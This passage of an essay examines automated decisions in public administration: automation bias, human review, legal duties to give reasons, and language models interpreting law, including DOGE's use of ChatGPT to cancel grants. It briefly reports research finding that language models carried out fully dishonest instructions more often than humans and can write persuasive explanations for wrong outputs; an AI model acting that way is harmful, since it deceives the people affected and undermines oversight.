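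Officials did better in an experiment closer to their own work. In three studies published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave people in the Netherlands a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. In the first study, with 605 participants, people followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The second, with 904, had the same result, but participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. In the third study, 1,345 civil servants neither followed the algorithm more than the expert nor showed selective adherence. They took part soon after the Dutch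 childcare scandal, and the researchers suggest that it had made officials more alert to discrimination.

Because the comparison was with an expert, the result doesn't show the officials judged independently. They may defer to a ministry circular as readily as to a program, as Bing's Norwegian officials did. Selective adherence could also easily affect how an official reads a vague term. An official who assumes a man in a spare room is usually a boyfriend would accept the 12-month rule in Marta's case without asking who buys the food.

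People who overrule a computer often do it badly. Green cites studies from several American jurisdictions in which judges frequently rejected a program's advice to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) reports an experiment in which people monitoring recommendations were less likely to adjust those with larger errors, whether or not the recommendations came from an algorithm. But keeping a human in the loop made people more willing to use the automated support.

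Another finding that Green cites applies to legal work better than any of these. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, a risk score led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other considerations, without noticing it. Interpretation consists largely of deciding which considerations count. If the screen shows Lind "22 months at shared address", she is likely to focus on addresses.

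The medical studies transfer less well to law, because a biopsy can show whether a radiologist was right, whereas a reviewer who defers to a bad reading of a statute gets no correction unless somebody sues. The experiments don't settle whether this makes automation bias worse in legal work or whether trained lawyers' own views about what a statute means make it milder.

### Does following the machine protect the official?

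An official may follow a program because it is safer for her. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models this mathematically. A judge with information suggesting that a defendant is not dangerous may still jail him as the algorithm recommends, because she fears the repercussions of releasing him. The recommendation affects both her beliefs and how much a mistake would harm her. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, models the opposite behaviour, in which low-skilled workers override good advice because following it would reveal their lack of ability. Neither model is based on observations of real officials. The Polish figures look more like the first model, since counsellors left a record of their reasons only when they disagreed with the program.

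Whether the public would excuse a human reviewer is a separate question. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) surveyed about 400 Americans online. The sample was younger and more liberal than the population. Each participant read eight short accounts of bail decisions, based on real defendants in Florida. In one experiment, a program or a second judge advised the judge. In the other, a program or a judge decided alone. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how much eight kinds of responsibility applied to the adviser or decision-maker. They blamed programs and humans about equally, and neither very much. They assigned humans more of the responsibility that comes with a task, such as having authority over it. They agreed most strongly that whoever gave the advice or made the decision should justify it, whether program or human.

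People are evidently willing to blame a program, which might comfort an official. But the first experiment measured blame only for the adviser, not for the judge who followed the advice, so it cannot show whether blame moved between them. The result on justification is closer to Marta's complaint, because people wanted reasons whether a person or a program had decided.

Delegation can also change the behaviour of the people who instruct the machine. In 2025, Nils Köbis and colleagues published a series of experiments in *Nature*, with more than 8,000 participants, in which people earned more for reporting higher rolls of a die. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% were honest when they wrote explicit rules for a program that reported for them. The share fell to between 12% and 16% when they only had to set the program a goal, somewhere between accuracy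 and profit, because they could then earn more without explicitly telling it to lie. In other experiments, language models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than human helpers did.

This applies more to the head of an agency than to Lind, because the participants gave instructions and reviewed nothing. An agency that tells a vendor to "reduce overpayments" with a learning system resembles the participants who set a goal, and it never has to ask anyone to misread "household". The comparison is fairly loose, because a harsh reading of a statute is often defensible in a way that misreporting a die roll is not, and officials don't pocket the savings. The officials behind Robodebt also managed to mislead people about a rule that was explicit.

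### The conditions under which review works

One strong field study supports human review. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff decide which reports of child neglect and abuse to investigate, with the help of a program that scores the risk. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that they overrode many of the program's wrong scores, although the county required a supervisor's approval. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the research credits their freedom to consider other information and overrule the score. It adds that this is more feasible where staff have experience of deciding without a program. Green cites the study as an exception to most of the evidence.

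Defenders of human review therefore reply to Green that it works under the right conditions. European data protection guidelines already require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". But the Dutch data protection authority noted in its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) that nobody has yet fully defined what makes oversight meaningful. The conditions usually proposed are that reviewers have authority, time, competence and a duty to record an independent view.

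The reviewer must have the authority to change the result. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) includes this authority in its definition of human intervention, and the Allegheny study supports the requirement. The Polish case, in which managers forbade changes, shows what happens without it. In 2020 the British exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and its external advisory group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied. But authority is not enough, since the American judges had it and often used it badly.

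When a program interprets the law, the reviewer also needs the authority to change the rule it applies, since restoring Marta's payments would leave the program unchanged. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2022), in *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?* ("Who is to blame when algorithms err?"), hold that the responsibility assigned to someone can never exceed her practical power to decide. With Vienna's Chamber of Labour, they developed an online tool that helps organisations work out who is responsible for what.

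The case for giving reviewers more time rests mostly on evidence about reviewers who have too little. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites studies indicating that complex tasks and time pressure may increase reliance on the computer, and a Polish counsellor with 20 seconds a question could hardly have examined the result. It doesn't follow that reviewers with more time would catch more errors, and longer reviews are expensive. If an official works 1,600 hours a year, reviewing 100,000 decisions takes about four officials at four minutes per decision and 21 at twenty minutes, so an agency that automated to save staff will want the shorter reviews.

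Ensuring that reviewers are competent is hard. Expertise did not protect the radiologists from automation bias, and Green reports that training can reduce the bias but not eliminate it. The EDPS recommends showing reviewers cases in which the system failed, because research has found that this helps. Experience of deciding unaided also seems to help, but people stop gaining it once their office automates. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the irony that a company automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check the machine. This may apply less to interpretation. Nobody adopted the 12-month rule on the grounds that it was a better reading of the statute than Lind's, so she may well be able to judge it if someone shows it to her.

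The duty to record an independent view has modest but encouraging experimental support. Even Green lists as promising the experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also cites evidence that people show less automation bias when they are accountable to others. The Polish system demanded reasons only from counsellors who disagreed, which made agreement the easy choice. If Lind had to write two sentences on whether Piotr belongs to the household before the screen showed her anything, agreeing would take as much effort as disagreeing, and the file would contain a human reading that Marta could challenge. The requirement would also use up much of the time the program was supposed to save.

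A reviewer who meets all these conditions may still share the agency's aims. The EU's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Some saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, some saw recommendations from a system without that feature, and others saw none. According to the EDPS, the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. In a benefit office under orders to save money, a careful official with an hour to spare could still write an independent justification for reading "household" broadly.

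An agency can at least test whether its reviewers notice errors. Some X-ray screening systems show staff fictional threats at unpredictable moments and then tell them what they missed, and the EDPS suggests that similar methods could keep other reviewers alert. A benefit office could add files to its reviewers' caseload in which the program's decision contradicts settled case law. This would test whether reviewers catch misreadings that a court has already corrected, but not how they handle open questions such as Piotr's.

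Before the program starts, Green would require the agency to justify it in writing and show evidence that its form of human review works. The agency would then publish the document and wait for public review and approval. Defenders of human review have little ground to object, since their own case depends on that evidence. This would also make the agency's leaders, rather than Lind, answer for the decision to rely on the program. The weakness is that the agency writes the document. The Cabinet committee that considered Robodebt also had a written proposal, which omitted the legal warning, although publication might have let outsiders notice the omission.

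## Reasons for automated decisions: what the law asks and what systems can give

If an official reviews Marta's case and leaves the result unchanged, the office must still send her a letter, and in most European countries that letter must give reasons. A good letter would explain how the office interpreted "household" so that she could dispute the interpretation, which a click on "approve" does not do. As a remedy, the duty to give reasons assumes that someone will have to interpret the word before the office can write its interpretation down.

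### What the duty to give reasons is for

The duty to give reasons requires an authority to tell the person affected the legal and factual grounds of its decision. Denmark and Germany impose it through general statutes on administrative procedure, and France has required written reasons for many kinds of decision since 1979. English law has no general duty to give reasons, but Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, quote an appeal judge who saw the common law moving towards one, under which authorities should normally give reasons unless they can justify not doing so. American courts ask whether an agency weighed the relevant factors, and may strike down a decision if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.

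The duty to give reasons exists partly to let people contest decisions. *What's in the Box?* (Olsen, Slosser and colleagues, 2019) traces it to the need to give citizens a real chance of challenging an authority in court. Marta can do little if she is told only "your payments end on 1 March", but she can dispute the reason "because you and your lodger share the fixed costs of the flat". The judge needs that reason too, because otherwise he has to guess which reading of the law the office applied.

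Reasons also commit the person who gives them. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's observation that a reason is typically broader than the decision it supports. If the office writes that Piotr belongs to Marta's household because he pays half the energy bill, it has taken a position on every lodger who does the same. An official who knows this has a motive to think before writing. Commitment is the purpose of giving reasons that matters most for the responsibility gap, because an office can commit itself to a reading of the law only if somebody there is prepared to defend it.

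### A cause and a justification

Someone who asks "Why did you stop my supplement?" may want a cause or a justification. A causal explanation identifies what produced the result, such as which inputs changed a score and by how much. A justification explains why the result is legally correct by stating which provision applies, what it means, and how the facts fall under it. People seldom notice the difference when Lind decides, because the grounds in her letter are more or less the reasons she decided as she did.

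The difference is clear when the office uses the learned score, which gave Marta's file 0.69 against a cut-off of 0.60. The table compares a causal explanation of that result with a statement of reasons for the same refusal.

| | Feature-weight explanation | Statement of reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Your case scored 0.69. Payments stop at 0.60. | The Act ends the supplement when a claimant and another adult "live together as a household". We take this to mean that they share a home and its fixed costs, because the supplement exists for pensioners who pay those costs alone. |
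| Facts | 22 months at a shared address: +0.44. Shared energy contract: +0.25. Joint bank account: none, 0.00. | Piotr has lived in your flat for 22 months. He pays you rent and half the energy bill. |
| Your objection | (no entry) | You told us that you bank and buy food separately. We accept this, but the supplement does not cover food, so it does not change the result. |
| What would change the result | Without the shared energy contract, your score would be 0.44 and payments would continue. | You would qualify again if you paid the fixed costs of the flat alone. You may appeal within 30 days. |

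Everything in the left-hand column is accurate. Marta can use it to check that the office has the right number of months, and she could use it to get her money back by taking Piotr's name off the energy contract. But it contains no claim about what "household" means, so she has no legal argument to answer. Asking why an energy contract should count for more than twelve months of living together doesn't help her either, because the weight came from old files and nobody chose it.

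The right-hand column may well be wrong. Marta could reply that the office can count Piotr's rent as income, but that a landlady does not form a household with a lodger merely because he pays her. A court could agree with her, and the office would then have to change its reading for everyone. She would not need to know that a computer was involved to make this argument or to win.

A model with three weights is also unusually easy to explain. For larger models, developers commonly build a second, simpler model that imitates the first, and report which features mattered in the imitation. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues regard the output of such methods as a clue for experts, who still have to work out the true cause. A claimant would need someone to translate that output, and even a perfect translation would provide only the kind of information in the left-hand column.

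### The same standard for machines and people

Henrik Palmer Olsen and his colleagues at the University of Copenhagen conclude from this distinction that the law needs no special standard for automated decisions. When a caseworker refuses a claim, people ask for the legal grounds, not for a record of her brain activity or the history of her training. Olsen and his colleagues argue that a citizen likewise needs the grounds for an automated decision rather than the mathematics that led to it.

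Their example is a Danish benefit for parents who stay at home with a child suffering from a "serious, chronic or long-term" illness. A proper refusal would name the child's disease, set out what makes an illness serious under the statute, and explain why the disease does not meet that standard. If a system's decision comes with such reasons, they argue, it meets the legal requirement even if no one can follow the system's calculations. Publishing the algorithm cannot make up for missing reasons. The authority remains fully responsible, and the parent can question it in ordinary language.

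They also have a practical motive. They think vague fears about black boxes delay useful systems, while existing law already has a tested threshold with democratic support. They consider transparent algorithms desirable, but think a legislature should not demand more of a machine than of an official.

To check that systems meet the standard, Olsen and colleagues propose an "administrative Turing test", named after Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a machine shows intelligence if a questioner cannot tell its written answers from a person's. In the 2019 version, an agency may use algorithmic decisions only when a caseworker cannot immediately distinguish them from human ones. Olsen and colleagues also describe how an office could run the test continuously. An official and a system each draft a decision in the same case. A senior official, who does not know which draft is the system's, chooses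 the more convincing one, finishes it and signs it. The office then adds the signed decision to the system's training data.

In a cheaper arrangement, the agency splits its caseload at random. Officials draft some decisions from scratch, the system drafts the rest, and a senior official again signs all of them. The officials' drafts matter because a system that learns only from its own output would keep applying the law as it stood when the system was trained. When doctors start to diagnose a new disease, for instance, somebody has to decide for the first time whether it is serious.

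Blind comparison has an advantage over Lind's review. Lind knows that the result on her screen came from the program, but the senior official does not know which draft is the computer's, so he cannot defer to it. He also has a text to examine instead of a number. However, an official still drafts every case in the paired version, so the office saves nothing on those cases. In the split version, the savings depend on how small a share of the cases officials still draft.

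The test can miss mistakes that the system and the official share, a weakness that matters more for interpretation. Suppose the office has misread "household" for ten years. The system learned from those files and the official learned from the colleagues who wrote them, so both drafts will contain the mistake and the senior official will have no correct reading to compare it with. A draft that passes for human may also be persuasive without being right, so choosing the more convincing draft can reward persuasion over accuracy.

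### The case against explanations by machines

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues, two legal scholars and a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, see persuasion as the main danger. They identify four purposes that giving reasons serves in law and examine whether a machine's explanation to the person affected can serve them.

Giving reasons should improve the decision. A judge who has to write an opinion slows down, considers what colleagues and higher courts will think, and may change her mind if the argument does not work on paper. These pressures do not affect a prediction algorithm, and an explanation generated after the prediction cannot change it.

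Reasons should give people a fair chance to contest a decision. This is difficult partly because lay people cannot read the charts that the usual explanation methods produce, and partly because the two sides want different things. A loan applicant wants an explanation to change the result, while the lender may want to protect its system, and several techniques exist for manipulating what these methods report.

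Reasons for a decision should also acknowledge both the person who decides and the person who receives the decision as agents. When a program decides, there is no deciding person to acknowledge. The three scholars also doubt that a machine can show the recipient this kind of respect, though they leave the question open.

The one purpose machines serve well is the last, strengthening the decision-maker's authority. People accept decisions more readily when they are given reasons. The paper cites research in which computer systems gave users a justification containing no information, and the users were still more willing to comply. It also cites a 2017 review of hundreds of studies, which found that research on explanations that show how a system works had levelled off or declined, while research on explanations that build trust or persuade had grown sharply. The paper warns that language models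 can write convincing explanations even for wrong outputs. A right to an explanation may therefore in some cases harm the people it should protect, by making them less likely to object.

This argument is strong against the left-hand column of the table, and against a right-hand column that no person has examined, but weaker against reasons that people give for a system they have chosen. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues concede that a duty to explain might influence designers and the agencies that use their systems, but they expect the effect to be small and leave it for further research. With a coded rule, the effect may not be small. An analyst who had to justify the 12-month rule in two paragraphs before launch would have faced similar pressure to a judge writing an opinion, and might have found that he had no argument beyond what the register contains. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues acknowledge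 in their conclusion that they offer no replacement for the right to explanation.

### Predictions that nobody can check

Eden Sarid and Omri Ben-Zvi defend the duty to give reasons against scholars who think that opaque software can satisfy it. Sarid and Ben-Zvi focus on what they call inscrutable algorithms, whose predictions nobody can independently verify when they are made. A forecast that a particular borrower will default usually meets this definition, but a face-recognition match does not, because an officer can compare the two photographs. They borrow the example of a program that predicts someone's taste in shoes from the fruit she buys for breakfast, which might be right even though nobody could explain why.

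Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that when the state gives a person reasons, it treats her as someone who can understand and judge what it does to her, and that a decision based on an inscrutable prediction withholds this respect. They reject the defence that designers can explain how they built the model, even if they cannot explain a particular prediction, and the familiar reply that human minds are black boxes too. They do not want to ban the technology, and they accept that better predictions may sometimes outweigh the loss of respect.

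The comparison with human minds also leaves out what happens after the decision. Lind may not know her deepest motives, but Marta can ask her a follow-up question, and the next lodger can hold her to the answer. Design explanations are a little more useful, at least to an agency head who has to justify buying a system, but Marta would not learn from them why Piotr counts.

The sociologist Max Weber called the growth of rational explanation in modern life "disenchantment", and saw bureaucracy, with its files and rules, as part of it. Sarid and Ben-Zvi worry that if agencies rely more and more on predictions that nobody can explain, public life may in the long run become mysterious again, even though the predictions are more accurate than what they replaced. This would be hard to measure, and many claimants probably found benefit offices mysterious before agencies used machine learning.

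Neither Marta's score nor the 12-month rule is inscrutable in their sense, since anyone can add up three numbers or compare 22 with 12. Marta would still lack a justification. An office could also sort files with a system that nobody understands, and then have an official decide each case on grounds the official can state and defend. For interpretation, whether people understand how the software works therefore matters less than whether anyone has adopted a reading of the law.

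### Keeping records of the whole process

A record of how the system's reading of the law was adopted may be more useful than any account of the model. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) propose an approach they call reviewability, in which organisations document the whole process behind an automated decision, from the first idea for the system to any later investigation.

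English administrative law worked for decades without a general duty to give reasons. Courts mostly ask whether the authority considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, relied on accurate facts and made the decision itself, rather than whether the decision was the best one. A reviewer can check much of this without understanding the model. To find out whether an authority relied on an irrelevant factor, the reviewer can look at which factors the designers selected, what data they trained the system on and what the authority entered in that case.

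Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages. When commissioning a system, an organisation would keep its definition of the problem, its impact assessment and its supplier contracts. When building the model, it would record how developers collected and prepared the data, then trained and tested the model. During decision-making, it would log how staff use the system and what follows from its decisions. The last stage covers audits and disclosure. They do not want organisations to record everything, because too much information can hide the important parts, just as too little can, and different people need different records.

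They also object to making the affected person do the checking. People have little choice about the systems that judge them, so it is unclear why they should have to learn how those systems work. In one Australian case the paper mentions, an applicant for a rental subsidy could not even find out how the system had calculated the subsidy, because the software belonged to another company.

A court would learn more about the 12-month rule from the commissioning records than from any letter written afterwards. Minutes of the project meeting might show that someone proposed 12 months because the register holds addresses, and that nobody mentioned lodgers. In the Robodebt case, the royal commission could establish who had removed the word "averaging" because the drafts had survived. But those records had existed since 2015, and they did not help the people who received the debts until an inquiry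 with the power to demand the files opened them. In Arkansas, nobody in the department could explain the hours of care, which suggests that agencies will not keep good records unprompted.

### What courts and legislators now require

The Italian Council of State has gone furthest in joining the two kinds of explanation. Its 2019 judgments on the schoolteachers require that an algorithm used by an authority be "knowable", including who made it, how they developed it, how it decides, which priorities it applies and which data they selected as relevant. The authority must also translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it, in terms that citizens and judges can understand. "We compare 22 with 12" would not meet this standard. The office would have to add that it takes "household" to mean a shared address, and Marta could then contest that reading before a judge. The court also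 refused to let software companies rely on commercial secrecy, because a firm that supplies tools for exercising public power accepts the transparency that comes with it.

EU data protection law also applies to private companies. In the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the agency had reached that result, it disclosed a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. But the information she received indicated a very good credit standing. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. Vienna's city authorities refused to enforce the ruling, and the dispute over enforcement reached the Court of Justice.

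On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation gives people whose credit is assessed automatically "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles *actually applied* to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The Court derived this from the right to contest an automated decision, which is of little use to someone who does not know the reasons for it. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release on the case, it may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which will decide how much the person may see. A national law may not exclude access as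 a rule merely because a trade secret is at stake.

The words "actually applied" help Marta most, because they make a false explanation unlawful. CK's own case, in which the account did not match the result, shows why that matters. But the right concerns how a system used somebody's personal data, so it leads to the left-hand column of the table. That suits a phone company, which applies its own risk policy and has no statute to interpret. A benefit office could meet the Court's standard in full without defending its reading of "household", and Marta would need administrative law to obtain that defence.

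Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* comes closer. When an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output, anyone significantly affected can demand an explanation from it if she considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies even when the decision is not fully automated, so Lind's click would not defeat it. The article does not mention interpretation, but a court could well count the interpretation of a contested term among the main elements. Article 86 would not cover the 12-month rule, because the Act does not cover rules that people alone have defined.

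It is not entirely clear when the right to an explanation in Article 86 starts to apply. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and that date still holds for everything the Digital Omnibus, the amendment of July 2026, did not postpone, according to a law firm's note, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amending text, published on EUR-Lex, postpones the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III but sets no new date for Article 86, so on paper the right has applied since August 2026. However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which for benefit systems start only on 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Until then an office can argue that it has no high-risk system to explain, and no court has settled the point.

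If a high-risk system was already in use before that date, the Act will apply to it only once its design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An office that introduced its scoring system in 2025 and did not change it might therefore not owe Marta an explanation under Article 86 until August 2030.

### Reasons that nobody held

In the 12-month rule example, Marta complains when her payments stop, and a lawyer in the legal department writes her a letter with the explanation in the right-hand column of the table. Most courts would accept this letter as a statement of reasons. But nobody at the office had interpreted the rule that way when the payments stopped, and the lawyer may not believe the interpretation either, since her task was to defend a result. Marta now has an answer, but the responsibility gap remains. She may be worse off if a well-written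 letter persuades her to give up.

Legal systems differ in how strictly they require the stated reasons for a decision to be the ones behind it. Danish law requires the reasons to be truthful, and EU law requires them to include the considerations that determined the decision. American courts have held since 1943 that they must judge an agency's decision by the grounds on which the agency acted, not by arguments its lawyers find later. German law is more lenient and lets an authority supply missing reasons until proceedings end in the last court that hears the facts.

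The stricter rules pose a problem for the Copenhagen argument. Olsen and colleagues are right that Marta needs a justification more than a causal account, but these rules require a justification that played a part in the decision. When a program decides, the only reading of the law that can have determined the result is one somebody adopted before the program ran. An office that wants to give truthful reasons therefore has to produce them while it is building the system, which is also when Cobbe and colleagues say it should keep records.

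One defence of reasons given after a decision is that officials and judges also find arguments for conclusions they have already reached. A late reason can also become a real one if the head of the agency reads the lawyer's letter, agrees with it and applies it from then on. The agency then holds a reading of the law that it did not hold before, and Marta can ask him about it.

One can check whether this has happened by comparing the reading in the letter with how the program treats other people. Suppose another pensioner, Ana, has let her brother sleep in her spare room for 14 months and charges him nothing. She pays all the fixed costs herself, so she would keep the supplement under the reading in Marta's letter. But the program's 12-month rule would stop it, so the office can't defend both the reading and the rule.

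An agency could test whether the reasons in its decision letters match its program's results by having an official apply those reasons to 200 files without seeing the results. At twenty minutes a file, this would take about 67 hours. If 30 files came out differently, the agency would be giving reasons for a rule it does not apply, and would have to change either the program or the letters. If all 200 matched, that would not prove that anyone had reasoned this way at the start, but the agency would at least be treating people according to the reasons in its letters. The agency could still be misreading the statute, which only a court can settle.

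Marta sees only her own letter and a judge hearing her appeal sees only her case, so neither can make the comparison. An auditor or ombudsman with access to the files could make it. The Australian Ombudsman's experience with Robodebt suggests that they would need to check the files themselves rather than rely on the agency's account of them.

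## Language models that interpret legal texts

The 12-month rule exists because an analyst had to define "household" in terms that could be checked against a population register. An office with a language model can skip that step. It gives the model the statute, the case law, Marta's file and an instruction (the prompt), and gets back a decision letter in ordinary prose. No programmer has fixed what "household" means. One draft may describe Piotr as a lodger with his own shelf in the fridge, outside the household. If an official asks for a refusal instead, the same model will produce an equally fluent letter saying that two adults who share a roof and an energy bill run one home.

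Pilving and Mikiver thought in 2020 that nobody should expect automated systems to interpret legal texts soon. In 2023, *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* still described the models of the day as "nowhere close" to what judging requires. It argued that they could not understand social context, make the contested moral choices by which judges develop the law, or justify a decision to the public.

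In *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*, McBride is unimpressed by OpenAI's announcement that GPT-4 had passed the American bar exam. She argues that such systems produce text resembling legal reasoning by an unrelated process, since a model does not weigh facts or reflect on what justice demands. Because this claim is about process, no test score could refute it, and it is of little help to an office that wants to know how often a model's readings of the law are right. She also argues that whoever writes the first draft influences the final document, so a model can change how the law affects people even if it understands nothing.

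### The ordinary meaning of "landscaping"

James Snell built an in-ground trampoline for a customer, a child got hurt on it, and Snell's insurer refused to cover the claim. His policy covered "landscaping" but did not define the word. On 28 May 2024 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit (2024) ruled for the insurer on a different ground, that Snell had denied in his application doing any work on recreational or playground equipment. Judge Kevin Newsom joined that opinion and wrote separately about the hours he had spent on the meaning of "landscaping" before the application turned out to decide the case.

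In his concurrence in Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co. (2024), Judge Kevin Newsom considered whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping." Dictionaries gave him no single test, and photographs of the trampoline left him feeling that it wasn't landscaping, though he couldn't explain why. Half as a joke, he had a clerk ask ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning, and its definition covered practical as well as decorative changes to land. They then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts, and ChatGPT said yes. Google's Bard gave a broad definition that included the trampoline and a narrow one that didn't, and called the matter one of opinion.

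Newsom argued for using such models mainly because they learn from an enormous amount of everyday writing, and American judges often look for the everyday meaning of a legal text. He also thought a judge who publishes his prompts is more open than one who picks a dictionary without explaining the choice. He took several objections seriously, including that models invent facts and that their training data contains little from people who rarely write online. He decided that his second question had been a mistake, because a model should help with what a word means and leave its application to the judge. He proposed that judges treat the answers as one more piece of evidence and not apply them "mechanistically".

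In September 2024, Newsom returned to the idea of consulting language models in a criminal case. Joseph Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier, taken the money and left, all within about a minute. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. The Eleventh Circuit held that its precedent settled whether Deleon had done so, so the models' answers again did not affect the outcome. Newsom had asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each what the phrase meant. According to AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings*, he found small variations around a common core, and thought that the answers in a survey of millions of Americans would vary in much the same way.

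A critic on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy replies that the models' answers change with the tone of a question, whereas facts don't, and that if the same question gets different answers, those answers are opinions. Newsom's comparison with a survey is also doubtful, because getting thirty answers from three models is more like asking three people ten times each than asking thirty people. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises a problem that would remain even if every answer agreed, which is that asking a model for the ordinary meaning assumes that there is one correct answer and that a capable model can supply it. On that view, Bard's table may have been the better answer, though less useful to a judge who has to decide.

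Newsom remained answerable. He signed the opinion, printed every question and answer from the trampoline case in an appendix, and explained what he concluded from them. An office would be answerable in the same way if it sent Marta its prompt, the model's answer, and an official's reasons for accepting that answer.

### Which rules does a statute require?

In 2025 the American government began using language models to interpret law on a much larger scale. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had set up to cut spending and regulation, wanted to know which federal regulations are required by statute, so that agencies could drop the rest. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, drawing on the Washington Post, reports a plan to analyse about 200,000 regulations and mark about 100,000 for deletion. At the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the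 tool had produced decisions on 1,083 sections in under two weeks, or more than a hundred each working day. Its errors included misreadings of the law, as the headline indicates.

HUD staff also saw a presentation on a tool called SweetREX, named after DOGE associate Christopher Sweet. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes a procedure that formally leaves people in charge of every interpretation. The model recommends keeping, deleting or partly deleting each rule, lawyers review the recommendations, and agency staff make the final decision.

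HUD (2026) released instructions to staff for a spreadsheet in which each row is a section of the regulations and one column gives the tool's finding on whether a statute requires it. Staff can agree, disagree or exclude the section. The sheet has a space for an explanation "if you disagree", which is then used in drafting the new rule. As in the Polish job centres, staff don't have to explain why they agree. Another document that FedScoop quotes makes elimination "the default case".

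"Required" is also a vague term. A statute may allow a rule without demanding it, or it may impose a duty that an agency can't carry out without such a rule. One example in HUD's instructions depends on whether a provision "implicitly" makes a section necessary. Lawyers could debate that question at length, but nobody reviewing a hundred sections a day will do so.

It is harder to find out who was responsible for these readings. Democracy Forward, the legal group that obtained the records, quotes a message informing staff that an analysis had identified sections for elimination "based on established criteria", but the message does not identify who established them. HUD withheld more than 100 documents about the project, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, and claimed that AI prompts fall under the privilege for an agency's internal deliberations. Texas once similarly refused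 to release the data model of its benefits system, but most claimants would have understood little of the source code, whereas anyone can read a prompt. If the instruction was to treat a rule as unnecessary unless a statute expressly requires it, that instruction is itself a legal interpretation, and withholding it hides the interpretation from everyone the rule protects.

HUD's press office did not answer FedScoop's questions, including whether the department had deployed SweetREX. A person familiar with the records could not tell whether the agency had rescinded any rule because of it. The documents are therefore good evidence of how officials meant to divide the work with the model, but hardly any evidence of what happened to the rules.

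Other plans go further and have models write the law that officials later interpret. The Department of Transportation intends to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, according to *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026), which draws on reporting by ProPublica. The department's general counsel thought a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and wanted rules that were "good enough". Staff feared that their job would shrink to proofreading. *Republican lawmakers look to AI for agency rules review* (FedScoop, 2026) describes a more cautious 2026 House bill, under which an AI tool would look for outdated rules once a year and the agency concerned would decide whether to act. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports increasing concern that agencies will find such decisions harder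 to explain and defend.

### More than 1,400 cancelled grants

*A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes an American court ruling on an agency that tried to distance itself from a language model. Early in 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" (DEI). Two young DOGE staff members went to the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds research, museums and films. They entered descriptions of hundreds of grants into ChatGPT and asked of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?"

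That question is vaguer than "household", and the two men left the model to determine what it covered. The model flagged a whaling museum that hoped to offer visitors an inclusive experience, and a documentary about the Colfax Massacre because the event had affected Black civil rights. DOGE adopted the results wholesale and terminated more than 1,400 grants.

In May 2026 a federal court held the grant cancellations unconstitutional because the government had punished disfavoured ideas and discriminated by race, sex and other protected characteristics. The government argued that the exchange with ChatGPT had only supplied context. The judge took this to mean "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT" and rejected it. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and used the model's rationales to end one grant after another.

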